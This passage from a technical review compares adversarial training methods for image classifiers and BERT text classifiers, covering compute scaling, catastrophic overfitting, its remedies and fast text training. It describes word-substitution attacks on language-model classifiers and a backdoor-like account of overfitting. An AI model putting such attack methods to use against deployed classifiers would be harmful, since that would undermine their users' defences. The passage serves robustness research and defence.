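With that exponent, doubling the compute raises 60% to 60.4%, and multiplying it by a hundred gives about 63%. Earlier research had found much faster growth for ordinary training. Electricity use rose almost in proportion to compute.

They also tried to reproduce a leading result with the published network, loss, data and schedule, but reached 59.92% under AutoAttack, compared with the 63.58% originally reported. By their own fit, closing that gap with compute would take several hundred times as much, though this is very approximate because the exponent was published to one digit. Small details of a training recipe can apparently matter more than a large increase in compute. Each configuration ran only once, so some of the gap could be chance.

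Both groups found that returns fall as compute grows and that synthetic data helps, and both concluded that scaling up current methods will not solve the problem. The fit by Bartoldson and colleagues implies that the next doubling of compute would add 1.9 points for a network with 10 million weights that sees 10 million images, compared with the 0.4 points implied by Debenedetti and colleagues.

The most likely reason is that the first group supplied new images as compute grew, while the second never had more than a million synthetic ones. Repeating the same images adds compute without adding much information. Debenedetti and colleagues saw robustness rise faster with compute when they used synthetic data. Their exponent also combines the effects of larger networks, more epochs and more attack steps, so a small average gain doesn't mean that each of these gives a small gain.

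### The leading results in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. The highest robust accuracies were 75.28% on CIFAR-10, 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and 62.12% on ImageNet, the last with a perturbation budget of $4/255$ instead of $8/255$. The newest model dated from 2024, which may reflect fewer submissions as much as slower progress. Robust models are still less accurate on clean images. The CIFAR-10 leader labels 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network.

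That leader has the same architecture as the 73.71% network but adds MeanSparse, a modification made after training. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the unmodified network first.) It scores 1.6 points higher, about the gain the scaling law predicts from four times the training compute. Scale therefore accounts for most of the recent record, but the last improvement came from MeanSparse, which requires neither more scale nor a stronger training attack.

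### Making each step cheaper

A developer who doesn't want to choose between attack steps and scale can try to make the steps more efficient. Language-model developers do this by attacking embeddings instead of searching over text. Developers of image networks and other models can reuse perturbations and make use of idle hardware.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reuses its perturbations from batch to batch. It splits a small language model's weights into thousands of simple components, trained so that switching off the ones irrelevant to a given text leaves the output unchanged. The attack searches for the combination of partly or fully switched-off components that changes the output most. It updates the perturbations three times per batch, and the last update uses a gradient from the same pass that trains the components. The updates add up to more than a million over 400,000 batches.

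Carrying a perturbation over from one batch to the next suits perturbations of components, because the components are the same in every batch. A perturbation fitted to one photograph is of little use on another. Free adversarial training also carries perturbations over, but Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training worked slightly better from a random start than from the previous batch's perturbation. Storing a separate perturbation for each image would help only if the network saw that image again, which rarely happens in the single-pass training behind the scaling laws.

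The reused attack was also weaker than a fresh one. At the end of training, it produced a divergence of 0.57 between the original and altered outputs, compared with 0.93 for a fresh attack. In a separate test, the divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of a fresh attack, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. The paper argues that complete resistance to such attacks would be too strict a goal, so these results are not necessarily a failure. It doesn't compare running time with that of an attack restarted on every batch, so the size of the saving is unknown.

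In *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU*, Zhan, Wang and Xiong (2025) saved time by attacking several batches at once. Each call to the attack has a fixed overhead for tasks such as launching programs on the processor and allocating memory. When the network is small and the hardware powerful, this overhead takes up most of the time, and attacking several batches takes no longer than attacking one. With a ResNet-18 on four RTX 6000 GPUs, they could attack six batches of 128 images in about the time of one.

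Their method, AttackRider, attacks $b$ batches in one call, shuffles the results, divides them into batches of the original size and updates the weights once for each. If an attack call takes $\sigma$ times as long as a weight update, the expected speedup is

$$\frac{b\sigma + b}{\sigma + b}$$

For PGD-10, with $\sigma = 10$ and $b = 6$, this is 4.1, and the measured speedup was 3.4. The table gives results for ResNet-18 without and with AttackRider. N-FGSM and TDAT are recent single-step methods.

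| Dataset | Training | Minutes | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 | 162 → 47 | 46.72% → 46.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, ten steps | 185 → 65 | 48.72% → 48.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | N-FGSM | 36 → 24 | 43.60% → 43.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | TDAT | 58 → 42 | 46.81% → 46.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-10 | 166 → 48 | 24.62% → 23.92% |
| TinyImageNet | PGD-10 | 340 → 228 | 16.15% → 15.90% |

The attacks in the later batches of each group are slightly outdated, because the weights have changed since the attack ran. This did little harm on CIFAR-10. Updating the weights once on all six batches together did much more harm, lowering PGD-10's accuracy to 42.6%.

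AttackRider makes multi-step attacks relatively faster. PGD-10 took 4.5 times as long as N-FGSM without it and twice as long with it. It saves time by using idle hardware capacity, but the amount of arithmetic stays the same. Zhan and colleagues exclude large vision and language models, and training with large batches on plentiful data, because those already keep the hardware busy. Developers who spend their compute on scaling would be doing these kinds of runs, so they should expect little help from AttackRider.

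### What a step would have to be worth

Neither scaling study measured how much robustness an extra attack step adds. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten steps throughout, so their scaling law has no term for the number of steps. Debenedetti and colleagues trained with one, two, five, seven and ten steps, and included the number of steps in a statistical model that predicts AutoAttack accuracy. They name synthetic data, the loss and network size as the most important inputs. This is mild evidence that the number of steps doesn't matter much, but an input's importance for prediction depends on which runs are included, and they don't report how much accuracy each step adds.

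The scaling law can still give a break-even point for using a weaker attack. Suppose a developer cuts the attack from ten steps to fewer and spends the saved compute equally on more weights and more images of the same quality. The table shows how much robust accuracy this would add if the law still holds with the weaker attack. The small run has 10 million weights and 10 million images, and the large run is the network that reached 73.71% robust accuracy.

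| Attack steps | Forward runs per iteration | Gain from savings, small run | Gain from savings, large run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 5 | 17 | 1.3 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 11 | 2.4 points | 1.0 points |
| 1 | 9 | 2.9 points | 1.2 points |

Cutting to one step is thus worthwhile in the small run only if the weaker attack lowers robustness by less than about 2.9 points. Published gaps fall on both sides of that threshold. Zhan and colleagues found that TDAT trailed ten-step TRADES by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10, while Wong and colleagues' best FGSM run trailed PGD-7 by 4.6. Both groups made many passes over the same 50,000 training images, so the comparison with the law is only approximate.

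The case for cutting attack steps is weaker in the large run, because extra weights and images add so little there. The last nine steps need to add only 1.2 points to justify using two-thirds of the compute. This goes against the simplest version of the scaling view, since the more a developer has already put into models and data, the less attack steps need to add to be worth using. Even so, training on large images has often used few steps. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022), for example, trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with two steps and tested it with forty.

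A larger model can't always make up for training against a weak attack. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that text classifiers trained against a weak random-token attack failed, at every size tested, to get the success rate of a stronger, gradient-guided attack down to 10%.

A proper test would vary steps, weights and images together at equal compute. It would also need to check for sudden failures such as catastrophic overfitting, because the break-even table assumes that robustness declines smoothly as the attack gets weaker. Using the saved compute for a longer run gives catastrophic overfitting more time to happen.

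## Whether single-step training collapses

Single-step training relies on the loss staying nearly linear within the perturbation budget throughout training. If training makes the loss curved, a single-step run can fail abruptly, wasting the compute spent on it. In experiments since 2020, some single-step runs have failed this way and others have not, depending on the perturbation budget, the data and the form of the step.

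### What happens during a collapse

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at $\epsilon = 8/255$. Around epoch 13, accuracy under FGSM suddenly rose on both training and test images, while accuracy under ten-step PGD suddenly fell. They describe this as overfitting to the weaker attack, unlike robust overfitting, in which the network overfits to the training images.

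The timing of collapse varies with the method and the training recipe. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports a collapse near epoch 30 for plain FGSM and near epoch 180 for a faster variant. A short run can therefore end before a collapse that would occur with longer training.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* tracked the collapse in more detail. In plain FGSM training, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Checkpoints saved every 25 batches showed that most of the drop happened over about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch. The table compares two checkpoints 100 batches apart.

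| Measure | Before the collapse | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A developer who watched only the training loss and clean accuracy would think the run was going well. A weak PGD test can also be misleading. Robust accuracy measured with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% during the collapse.

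### Why the single step stops working

FGSM measures the slope at its starting point and then jumps the full distance. Suppose that the loss at a fraction $t$ of the way along this jump is

$$L(t) = 0.2 + 8t(1-t)$$

The slope at $t=0$ is positive, so FGSM steps straight to $t=1$, where the loss is 0.2, the same as on the clean image. At $t=0.5$ the loss is 2.2, so the network assigns the right class a probability of only 11%. PGD with steps of a quarter of the distance reaches that point in two steps. FGSM training never includes that point, so the high loss there doesn't count toward the training loss.

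Collapsed networks behave much like this example. Teymourian and colleagues found that a collapsed network trained at $8/255$ resisted FGSM perturbations of size $6/255$ but failed against smaller ones of $2/255$. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli likewise found a new decision boundary between the clean image and the full FGSM step. After the collapse, the training attack is nearly harmless, so the network is in effect training on clean images and its clean accuracy rises.

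Researchers disagree about what starts the process. *ZeroGrad* (2021) attributes it to tiny, fragile input gradients. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves a pixel with almost no influence on the loss as far as the most important one, and a small weight update can reverse that pixel's direction.

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular answer. They argue that the perturbations come to contain a pattern specific to each class, and that the network learns to identify the class from it. This resembles the label leaking that Mądry and colleagues suspected.

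Zhao and colleagues tested whether class-specific patterns in the perturbations contribute to the collapse by adding a training term based on the distance between each perturbation and the average for its class. At a budget of $16/255$, ordinary FGSM with a random start ended with 0% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 34% for the version with the extra term. This suggests that class-specific patterns do contribute, at least at this large budget. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images helped, but the problem soon returned.

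Curvature along the FGSM direction can't explain every collapse. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw one when they trained against one step of DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. The attack's perturbations became too short to be effective, and no new boundary appeared along the step.

### The main remedies and their cost

GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, penalizes curvature directly. It adds $\lambda(1-A)$ to the training loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $A$ is a measure of gradient alignment that equals 1 for a linear loss. Reducing this term requires differentiating through a gradient, so GradAlign takes about three times as much compute as FGSM training.

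Other methods adapt the length of the step. An early one tries several points along the FGSM direction and uses the nearest one that already fools the network. Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, avoids the extra runs by comparing two gradients that training computes anyway. Let $g$ be the input gradient before the attack step, $g'$ the one after it, and $p$ the sign of $g$. The ratio

$$r = \frac{p^\top g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}$$

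is the slope at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start. It equals 1 if the loss is linear. If the loss is quadratic, the slope falls steadily and the loss peaks at $1/(1-r)$ times the length of the step. SORA therefore limits the next batch's step to

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(2\epsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-r}\right)$$

with $r$ averaged over recent batches. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, the step keeps its maximum length of $16/255$ as long as $r$ is at least 0.68. If $r$ falls to 0.5, the limit drops to about $10/255$. SORA then draws a separate step for each colour value of each pixel, between zero and this limit.

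N-FGSM relies on stronger noise instead. It is the method that de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, in *Make Some Noise*, developed from the random-start FGSM of Wong and colleagues:

$$\tilde{x} = x+\eta, \quad \eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-2\epsilon, 2\epsilon), \qquad x' = \tilde{x} + \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,\tilde{x},y)\right)$$

N-FGSM adds noise of up to twice the budget $\epsilon$ and doesn't clip the result back to $\epsilon$, so it always keeps the full gradient step. In Wong and colleagues' version, clipping removes the gradient step completely if the noise has already pushed a pixel to $+\epsilon$ and the gradient pushes the same way. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli had already found that removing only the clipping raised robust accuracy from 43.6% to 47.6% at $8/255$ and delayed collapse until the budget exceeded $11/255$.

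The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, averaged over three runs. Each network was trained for 30 epochs with the same perturbation budget used to test it. The cost column is relative to FGSM, and its PGD values are calculated from the number of passes.

| Training | Cost | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 67.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
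| FGSM, random start | 1 | 66.1% | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 67.1% | 48.1% | 36.4% | 27.7% |
| GradAlign | 3 | 67.1% | 48.1% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
| PGD-2 | 1.5 | 67.6% | 49.6% | 38.1% | 9.6% |
| PGD-10 | 5.5 | 68.3% | 51.3% | 39.9% | 32.2% |

N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign with a third of the compute. The early step-search method used 1.5 times as much compute as FGSM and reached only 33.0% robust accuracy at $8/255$. PGD-2 offered a better trade-off between robustness and compute than GradAlign up to $12/255$, but some of its runs collapsed at larger perturbation budgets, so a second step delays collapse but doesn't prevent it.

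PGD-10's lead over N-FGSM grew from 1.2 points at $4/255$ to 4.6 at $16/255$. The lead was much larger on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, at 8.3 points for $8/255$ and 11.5 for $12/255$. This fits the argument for multi-step attacks that extra steps matter more as the perturbation budget grows, even when single-step training doesn't collapse.

N-FGSM also casts doubt on Andriushchenko and Flammarion's earlier argument that a random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation. N-FGSM avoids the collapse even though the mean squared length of its perturbations is 2.3 times that of FGSM's. Lengthening the gradient step without adding noise did not help. The noise seems to keep the loss smooth during training, since networks trained with N-FGSM ended with nearly linear loss surfaces, much like those trained with GradAlign.

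### Where N-FGSM fails

N-FGSM's developers reported no collapse on CIFAR-10, even at $24/255$. However, *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) reported collapses at $20/255$ and $24/255$ with the same type of network and a similar 30-epoch schedule. At these budgets, the outcome may depend on chance or small details of the setup.

De Palma and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse with certified training, which is designed to produce networks whose robustness can be proved. Certified training usually relies on interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces each pixel with the range of values the attacker could give it and passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. The resulting output ranges contain every output an allowed attack could produce. They are usually much wider than the true ranges, so a loss based on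 them overestimates the worst case, whereas an attack underestimates it.

One of their methods, Exp-IBP, combines the two losses as

$$L_{\text{attack}}^{\,1-a} \cdot L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,a}$$

where $a$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the IBP loss. A cheaper method, ForwAbs, penalizes an estimate of the width of the output ranges. It replaces every weight with its absolute value and needs only one extra forward run. For a unit with weights 3 and −2 and inputs that can each move by 0.1 in either direction, the width is $2 \times 0.1 \times (3+2) = 1$.

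The next table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a seven-layer network trained for 160 epochs.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.8% | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.9% | 17.6% | 14.4% |
| IBP alone | 29.4% | 21.7% | 16.7% |
| PGD-5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 11.5% |
| PGD-10 | 40.1% | 21.1% | 15.1% |

ForwAbs prevented the collapse, and at $24/255$ it beat PGD-5. IBP, which uses no attack, beat PGD-10 at the two larger budgets. However, the best network at $24/255$ classified only one image in six correctly under attack, and tuning for robustness at this budget lowered clean accuracy considerably.

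The benefits were weaker on CIFAR-100, where PGD-10 reached 6.2% at $24/255$ and ForwAbs 4.3%. Certified training can therefore stabilize single-step training on easy data at very large perturbation budgets, but it is not yet a general replacement for PGD.

N-FGSM can also fail at ordinary budgets on unfamiliar datasets. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, Teymourian and colleagues measured AutoAttack accuracy at $8/255$ of 1.9% for N-FGSM and 35.5% for SORA. They searched for better settings for the older methods but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10. When they removed SORA's adaptive step limit, its accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.6% to 17.2%, so this limit accounts for much of its success there.

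### Fast methods under one training recipe

*FastAT Benchmark*, published in April 2026, gives the best comparison at $8/255$ because its methods share a training recipe. Each run lasts 100 epochs and uses a running average of the weights as the final model. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy and training time for some of the methods. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

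| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes, CIFAR-10 | Minutes, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 | 476 |
| PGD, no averaging | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 116 | 476 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 | 255 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 | 191 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.6% | 26.2% | 18.7% | 30 | 167 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 | 599 |
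| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 | 136 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 | 135 |

LIET, which removes information about the label from the attack, came within half a point of PGD on both CIFAR datasets and matched it on Tiny-ImageNet. It took 33–40% as long as PGD. This is strong evidence that a good single-step method can nearly match PGD at $8/255$ on these datasets.

Averaging the weights raised PGD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.2 points and took only 1% more time. This changes how PGD compares with N-FGSM, which is 3.4 points better than PGD without averaging but 2.7 points worse than PGD with it. The second comparison is the fair one because the fast methods all use averaging.

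The benchmark confirms that N-FGSM is about as robust as GradAlign and needs roughly a third of the training time. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took longer than PGD, so it lost the speed advantage that single-step training is meant to provide. Other published claims held up less well. NuAT, which penalizes differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images, was the best single-step method on CIFAR-10 but one of the worst on the two harder datasets.

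ELLE, a newer method designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting, averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two normal runs near 47% and one that collapsed to about 3% would produce those figures. SSAT, the early step-search method, scored 51.5% under 50-step PGD but only 38.3% under AutoAttack, so its ranking depends heavily on the test.

### Resetting the weights after a collapse

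*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* uses the same benchmark but looks for the failure in the weights. As well as the current weights $w$, it tracks their running average $\bar{w}$, updated after every batch:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w$$

While the current weights collapsed, this average kept an accuracy of 44–46% under PGD-10. This is partly because the average changes slowly, with 95% of it still coming from earlier weights a hundred batches after any point. But it often lasted longer than this would suggest. In 7 of the 11 CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark that collapsed, the average did not collapse within the 100 epochs.

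The paper then measured the network at points along a straight line from the average weights to the current weights, generating new attacks on the images at each point. After a collapse, the single-step training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole line, while robust accuracy fell by 69–77%. Since the training loss hardly changes in this direction, its gradient can't move the weights back.

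This evidence complements the curvature explanation. The training loss does not reflect the change because FGSM steps past the inputs on which the network now fails. The experiment shows where the weights go but not why they first move in that direction.

The paper's remedy is a reset rule:

1. After each epoch, measure accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images.
2. If it is more than 8 points below the best value so far, replace the current weights with their running average.
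3. Wait at least three epochs before another reset, and allow at most five in a run.

The threshold comes from earlier runs, in which healthy runs never dipped by more than 6.5 points and every collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of 8 gave a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset an epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and gave 7.9%.

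The rule needs a training method whose average stays robust. The paper uses a single-step attack with two penalties on the difference between clean and attacked outputs. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of the four did with them. With resets, AutoAttack accuracy averaged 50.5% on CIFAR-10, level with PGD. Accuracy was 27.2% on CIFAR-100 and 20.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, slightly above PGD on both. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest other fast methods and about two hours for PGD.

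Most of this robustness comes from the training method rather than the resets, since only one CIFAR-10 run needed them and no run on the other datasets did. The paper tuned the penalties separately for each dataset but took the results for competing methods from the benchmark, so leads of about half a point may partly reflect tuning. Four runs without a collapse are also too few to show that collapse is rare, because by the paper's calculation they are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

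Resets did not fix plain FGSM, whose average drifts along with its weights. With resets, it reached 38.3%, about the same as the benchmark's result from keeping the best checkpoint.

### Choosing an attack by budget

For small images like CIFAR-10's, N-FGSM is a sensible default up to about $6/255$. Plain FGSM is often just as robust in this range, but N-FGSM takes the same compute and is less likely to collapse. In de Jorge and colleagues' tests, plain FGSM had already collapsed at $4/255$ on SVHN and, in some runs, at $6/255$ on CIFAR-100. Zhao and Bagchi's experiments showed that fine-tuning an already robust model is a more favourable case for single-step training.

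At $8/255$, the choice depends on how much the last few points of robust accuracy matter. N-FGSM trains in about a quarter of the time PGD takes but loses two to three points on CIFAR-10. LIET loses much less and takes somewhat longer than N-FGSM. On data unlike the standard benchmarks, a developer should first run a short comparison with PGD, or use an adaptive method such as SORA.

For perturbation radii from $10/255$ to $16/255$, PGD with around ten steps is the better choice if robustness matters more than training time, especially on data like SVHN. N-FGSM is still usable on CIFAR-10 when compute is scarce. Beyond $16/255$, single-step training needs an additional safeguard such as ForwAbs, and absolute robustness is low with any method.

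Any single-step run should include an occasional PGD test. Wong and colleagues ran these tests on a small batch of training images and stopped training when robustness collapsed. On CIFAR-10, testing 128 images with PGD-10 once per epoch adds about 1.3% to the passes in N-FGSM training. The sampling error is about 4 points, small enough to detect a fall from 45% to near zero. The 8-point reset rule needs a larger sample, and testing 1,000 images per epoch would add about 10%. A collapse can finish between two tests, so the developer also needs a saved copy of earlier weights.

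Teymourian and colleagues track the cosine between the input gradients before and after the attack step, which can give some warning of collapse between tests. Training already computes both gradients. In one FGSM run, the cosine began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

Neither check replaces a final AutoAttack test on separate images. In one collapsed run in the weight-drift study, PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images stayed at 59% to the end of training, but AutoAttack accuracy on the test set was below 8%.

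## Whether extra steps help text classifiers at equal training time

With the same number of epochs, PGD keeps a small lead over good single-step methods on images. But one epoch of PGD takes as long as several single-step epochs, so a single-step method can train for more epochs in the same time. Yang and colleagues compared the two at equal training time on text classifiers. Their single-step method, Fast Adversarial Training (FAT), beat PGD by as much as 44.5 percentage points, but most of that margin came from training for more epochs, and some of it may not be real robustness.

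### Two regularities in embedding perturbations

FAT rests on two observations about BERT. The first is that single-step and multi-step attacks produce perturbations whose signs mostly agree. When Yang and colleagues attacked the embeddings of 1,000 IMDB reviews with one gradient step and with several, the signs matched in more than 90% of dimensions, whether BERT had been fine-tuned normally or trained with PGD. Unrelated perturbations would match in about 50%. If the values were normally distributed, 90% agreement would correspond to a cosine of about 0.95, so the two perturbations would point in almost the same direction.

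Some of this agreement is inevitable, because PGD's first step follows the same gradient as a single-step attack from the same starting point. FAT also moves each word's embedding very little. A perturbation of length 0.2, spread evenly over an average IMDB review of 268 words, moves each embedding by only 0.012. The loss may be close to linear at that distance, in which case even supporters of multi-step attacks would expect one step to be enough.

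The second observation is that perturbations persist. During FAT training, the perturbations of the same review in consecutive epochs had the same sign in 77–97% of dimensions. FAT therefore stores a perturbation $\delta_i$ for each training text and uses it to choose the next starting point:

1. Before training, set every $\delta_i$ to small random noise.
2. When text $i$ comes up, keep the signs of its stored perturbation and draw new random sizes:
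$$\delta^0 = \frac{u \odot \mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)}{\sqrt{nd}}, \qquad u \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0, \epsilon_0)$$
3. Compute the embedding gradient $g$ at $\delta^0$ and take one step, without projection:
$$\delta_i \leftarrow \delta^0 + \epsilon \cdot \frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$
4. Update the weights on the perturbed text and store the new $\delta_i$.

Here $n$ is the number of words, $d$ is the embedding dimension, and $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication. With the recommended $\epsilon_0 = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the starting perturbation is about 0.03 long, so the new gradient determines most of the result. Storing only the signs for IMDB's 25,000 training reviews would take about 0.6 gigabytes, compared with about 20 gigabytes for full perturbations in 32-bit precision.

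A variant called FAT-$I$ computes a new perturbation only every $I$ epochs and reuses the stored one in between. This skips the attack pass in those epochs, so training takes $(I+1)/(2I)$ of the usual time, or three-quarters for $I=2$ and two-thirds for $I=3$.

### Sixty passes each

In an equal-time test on BERT, Yang and colleagues compared 30 epochs of FAT with ten of PGD-5, which is 60 passes per text for each. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler on 800 test texts from each dataset. The AG News task is to classify news articles by topic, and QNLI is one of the GLUE tasks. The ten-epoch FAT results come from *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2025), the later conference version of the same research.

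| Training | Epochs | Passes per text | IMDB | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 10 | 24.5% | 20.5% | 5.3% |
| Flooding-X | 10 | 10 | 40.5% | 42.4% | 27.9% |
| PGD-5 | 10 | 60 | 26.3% | 37.2% | 28.1% |
| FAT | 10 | 20 | 37.8% | 37.1% | 29.1% |
| FAT-3 | 30 | 40 | 64.0% | 60.1% | 45.8% |
| FAT-2 | 30 | 45 | 68.8% | 60.4% | 48.4% |
| FAT, random start | 30 | 60 | 67.3% | 60.8% | 44.8% |
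| FAT | 30 | 60 | 70.8% | 62.3% | 48.3% |

FAT's advantage over PGD held under two other attacks. On IMDB, FAT scored 55.1% and PGD 21.3% under BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to propose replacement words. Under TextBugger, which also misspells words, FAT scored 75.0% and PGD 52.3%. Both methods had a clean accuracy of 95.0%. FAT offered little protection against MAYA, an attack that can rephrase whole sentences. FAT's accuracy on IMDB fell to 8.8%, compared with 4.3% for ordinary BERT.

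Starting from the stored signs improved results under TextFooler by 1.5 to 3.5 points. Each figure has a sampling error of nearly 2 points, so none of these gains is conclusive on its own. On AG News, the random start did slightly better under the other two attacks.

### What the extra epochs contributed

Yang and colleagues copied the figures for PGD and ordinary BERT in this comparison from *Flooding-X*, in which Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) ran PGD with five steps for ten epochs and tested the final model. The FAT and PGD runs therefore differ in epochs and starting point as well as in steps, and perhaps in perturbation size.

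The copied IMDB figure looks unusually weak, at only 1.8 points above ordinary training. PGD did much better when Yang and colleagues ran it themselves for the 2025 version. On IMDB with RoBERTa, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 14.5% to 49.4%. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, it raised BERT's accuracy from 19.0% to 66.5%. FAT still led by about 25 points in both tests, with 74.4% and 92.0%.

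Most of FAT's lead came from the extra epochs. After ten epochs, with a third of PGD's passes, FAT matched PGD on AG News and led by one point on QNLI. It led by 11.5 points on IMDB, but the PGD figure there is doubtful. Training FAT for 30 epochs instead of ten added 33.0 points on IMDB, 25.2 on AG News and 19.2 on QNLI.

Yang and colleagues also trained with PGD for 30 epochs on IMDB. It scored slightly higher than single-step training with a random start and slightly lower than full FAT, which would put it between 67.3% and 70.8% if these were the same FAT models as in the table. The four extra steps per batch tripled the training time and, on that assumption, added at most about 3.5 points. Starting from the stored signs added at least as much without an extra pass.

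At equal training time, a single step works better because it allows more epochs. This advantage should shrink once further epochs stop helping. On AG News and QNLI, FAT's accuracy under attack rose much more slowly after 30 epochs, and on IMDB it fell slightly. FAT showed no sign of the catastrophic overfitting that affects single-step image training. A developer with enough compute for far more than 60 passes per text has some reason to try more steps, but the gain is probably small.

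Training length can matter just as much for other methods. With RoBERTa on IMDB, ASCC, which builds its perturbations by blending the embeddings of synonyms, had 2.3% accuracy under TextFooler after about five hours of training and 51.9% after about ten. FAT's accuracy rose from 30.9% to 74.4% with the same increase in training time.

Flooding-X complicates the argument for any attack during training. It never attacks the text. Instead, it keeps the training loss $J$ from falling much below a chosen level $b$ by minimizing

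$$|J - b| + b$$

When the loss drops below the threshold $b$, Flooding-X reverses the update to raise the loss again. With ten passes per text, it beat the copied PGD results on IMDB and AG News and nearly tied them on QNLI. Liu and colleagues measured 1,087 seconds per IMDB epoch for the method's basic version, 1,059 for ordinary training and 5,664 for PGD. A developer with time for only 10 to 20 passes may therefore do as well without an attack, although longer FAT training did much better.

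### Perturbation size

Perturbation size may also have contributed to FAT's lead. Li and colleagues trained BERT on AG News with several budgets and got the following accuracy under attack:

| Budget | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 45.1% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

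Ordinary BERT's accuracy was 19.1% under TextFooler and 27.2% under BERT-Attack. Under TextFooler, PGD with a budget of 0.01 was hardly more accurate than ordinary BERT, but increasing the budget to 0.1 doubled PGD's accuracy. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Yang and colleagues' because Li and colleagues limited the attacks more strictly, for example by allowing changes to at most 30% of the words in an AG News article.

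FreeLB++ (FreeLB without projection) with 30 steps reached 51.5% under TextFooler, though the extra steps also allowed larger perturbations. It scored 41.8% under BERT-Attack, slightly below standard FreeLB in the same comparison.

Altinisik and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their budget of 0.003 was less than a third of the smallest in the table. On IMDB, TextFooler's success rate rose from 80.6% against ordinary BERT to 94.7% against the PGD-trained model. The success rate of A2T, which uses embedding gradients to choose the words it replaces, fell from 59.5% to 43.0%. Training on tiny embedding perturbations may have made those gradients less useful to A2T without making the model more resistant to word changes.

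Perturbation size probably doesn't explain FAT's improvement between 10 and 30 epochs. Yang and colleagues tried values of $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 1. FAT's accuracy under attack changed little between 0.1 and 0.4 and was highest at 0.2, while larger values lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Perturbation size may still explain part of the gap between FAT and the copied PGD figures if Liu and colleagues used much smaller perturbations.

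### How extreme confidence can look like robustness

TextFooler ranks words by how much the model's probability for the correct answer falls when each one is removed. If the probability hardly changes, TextFooler can't identify which words matter.

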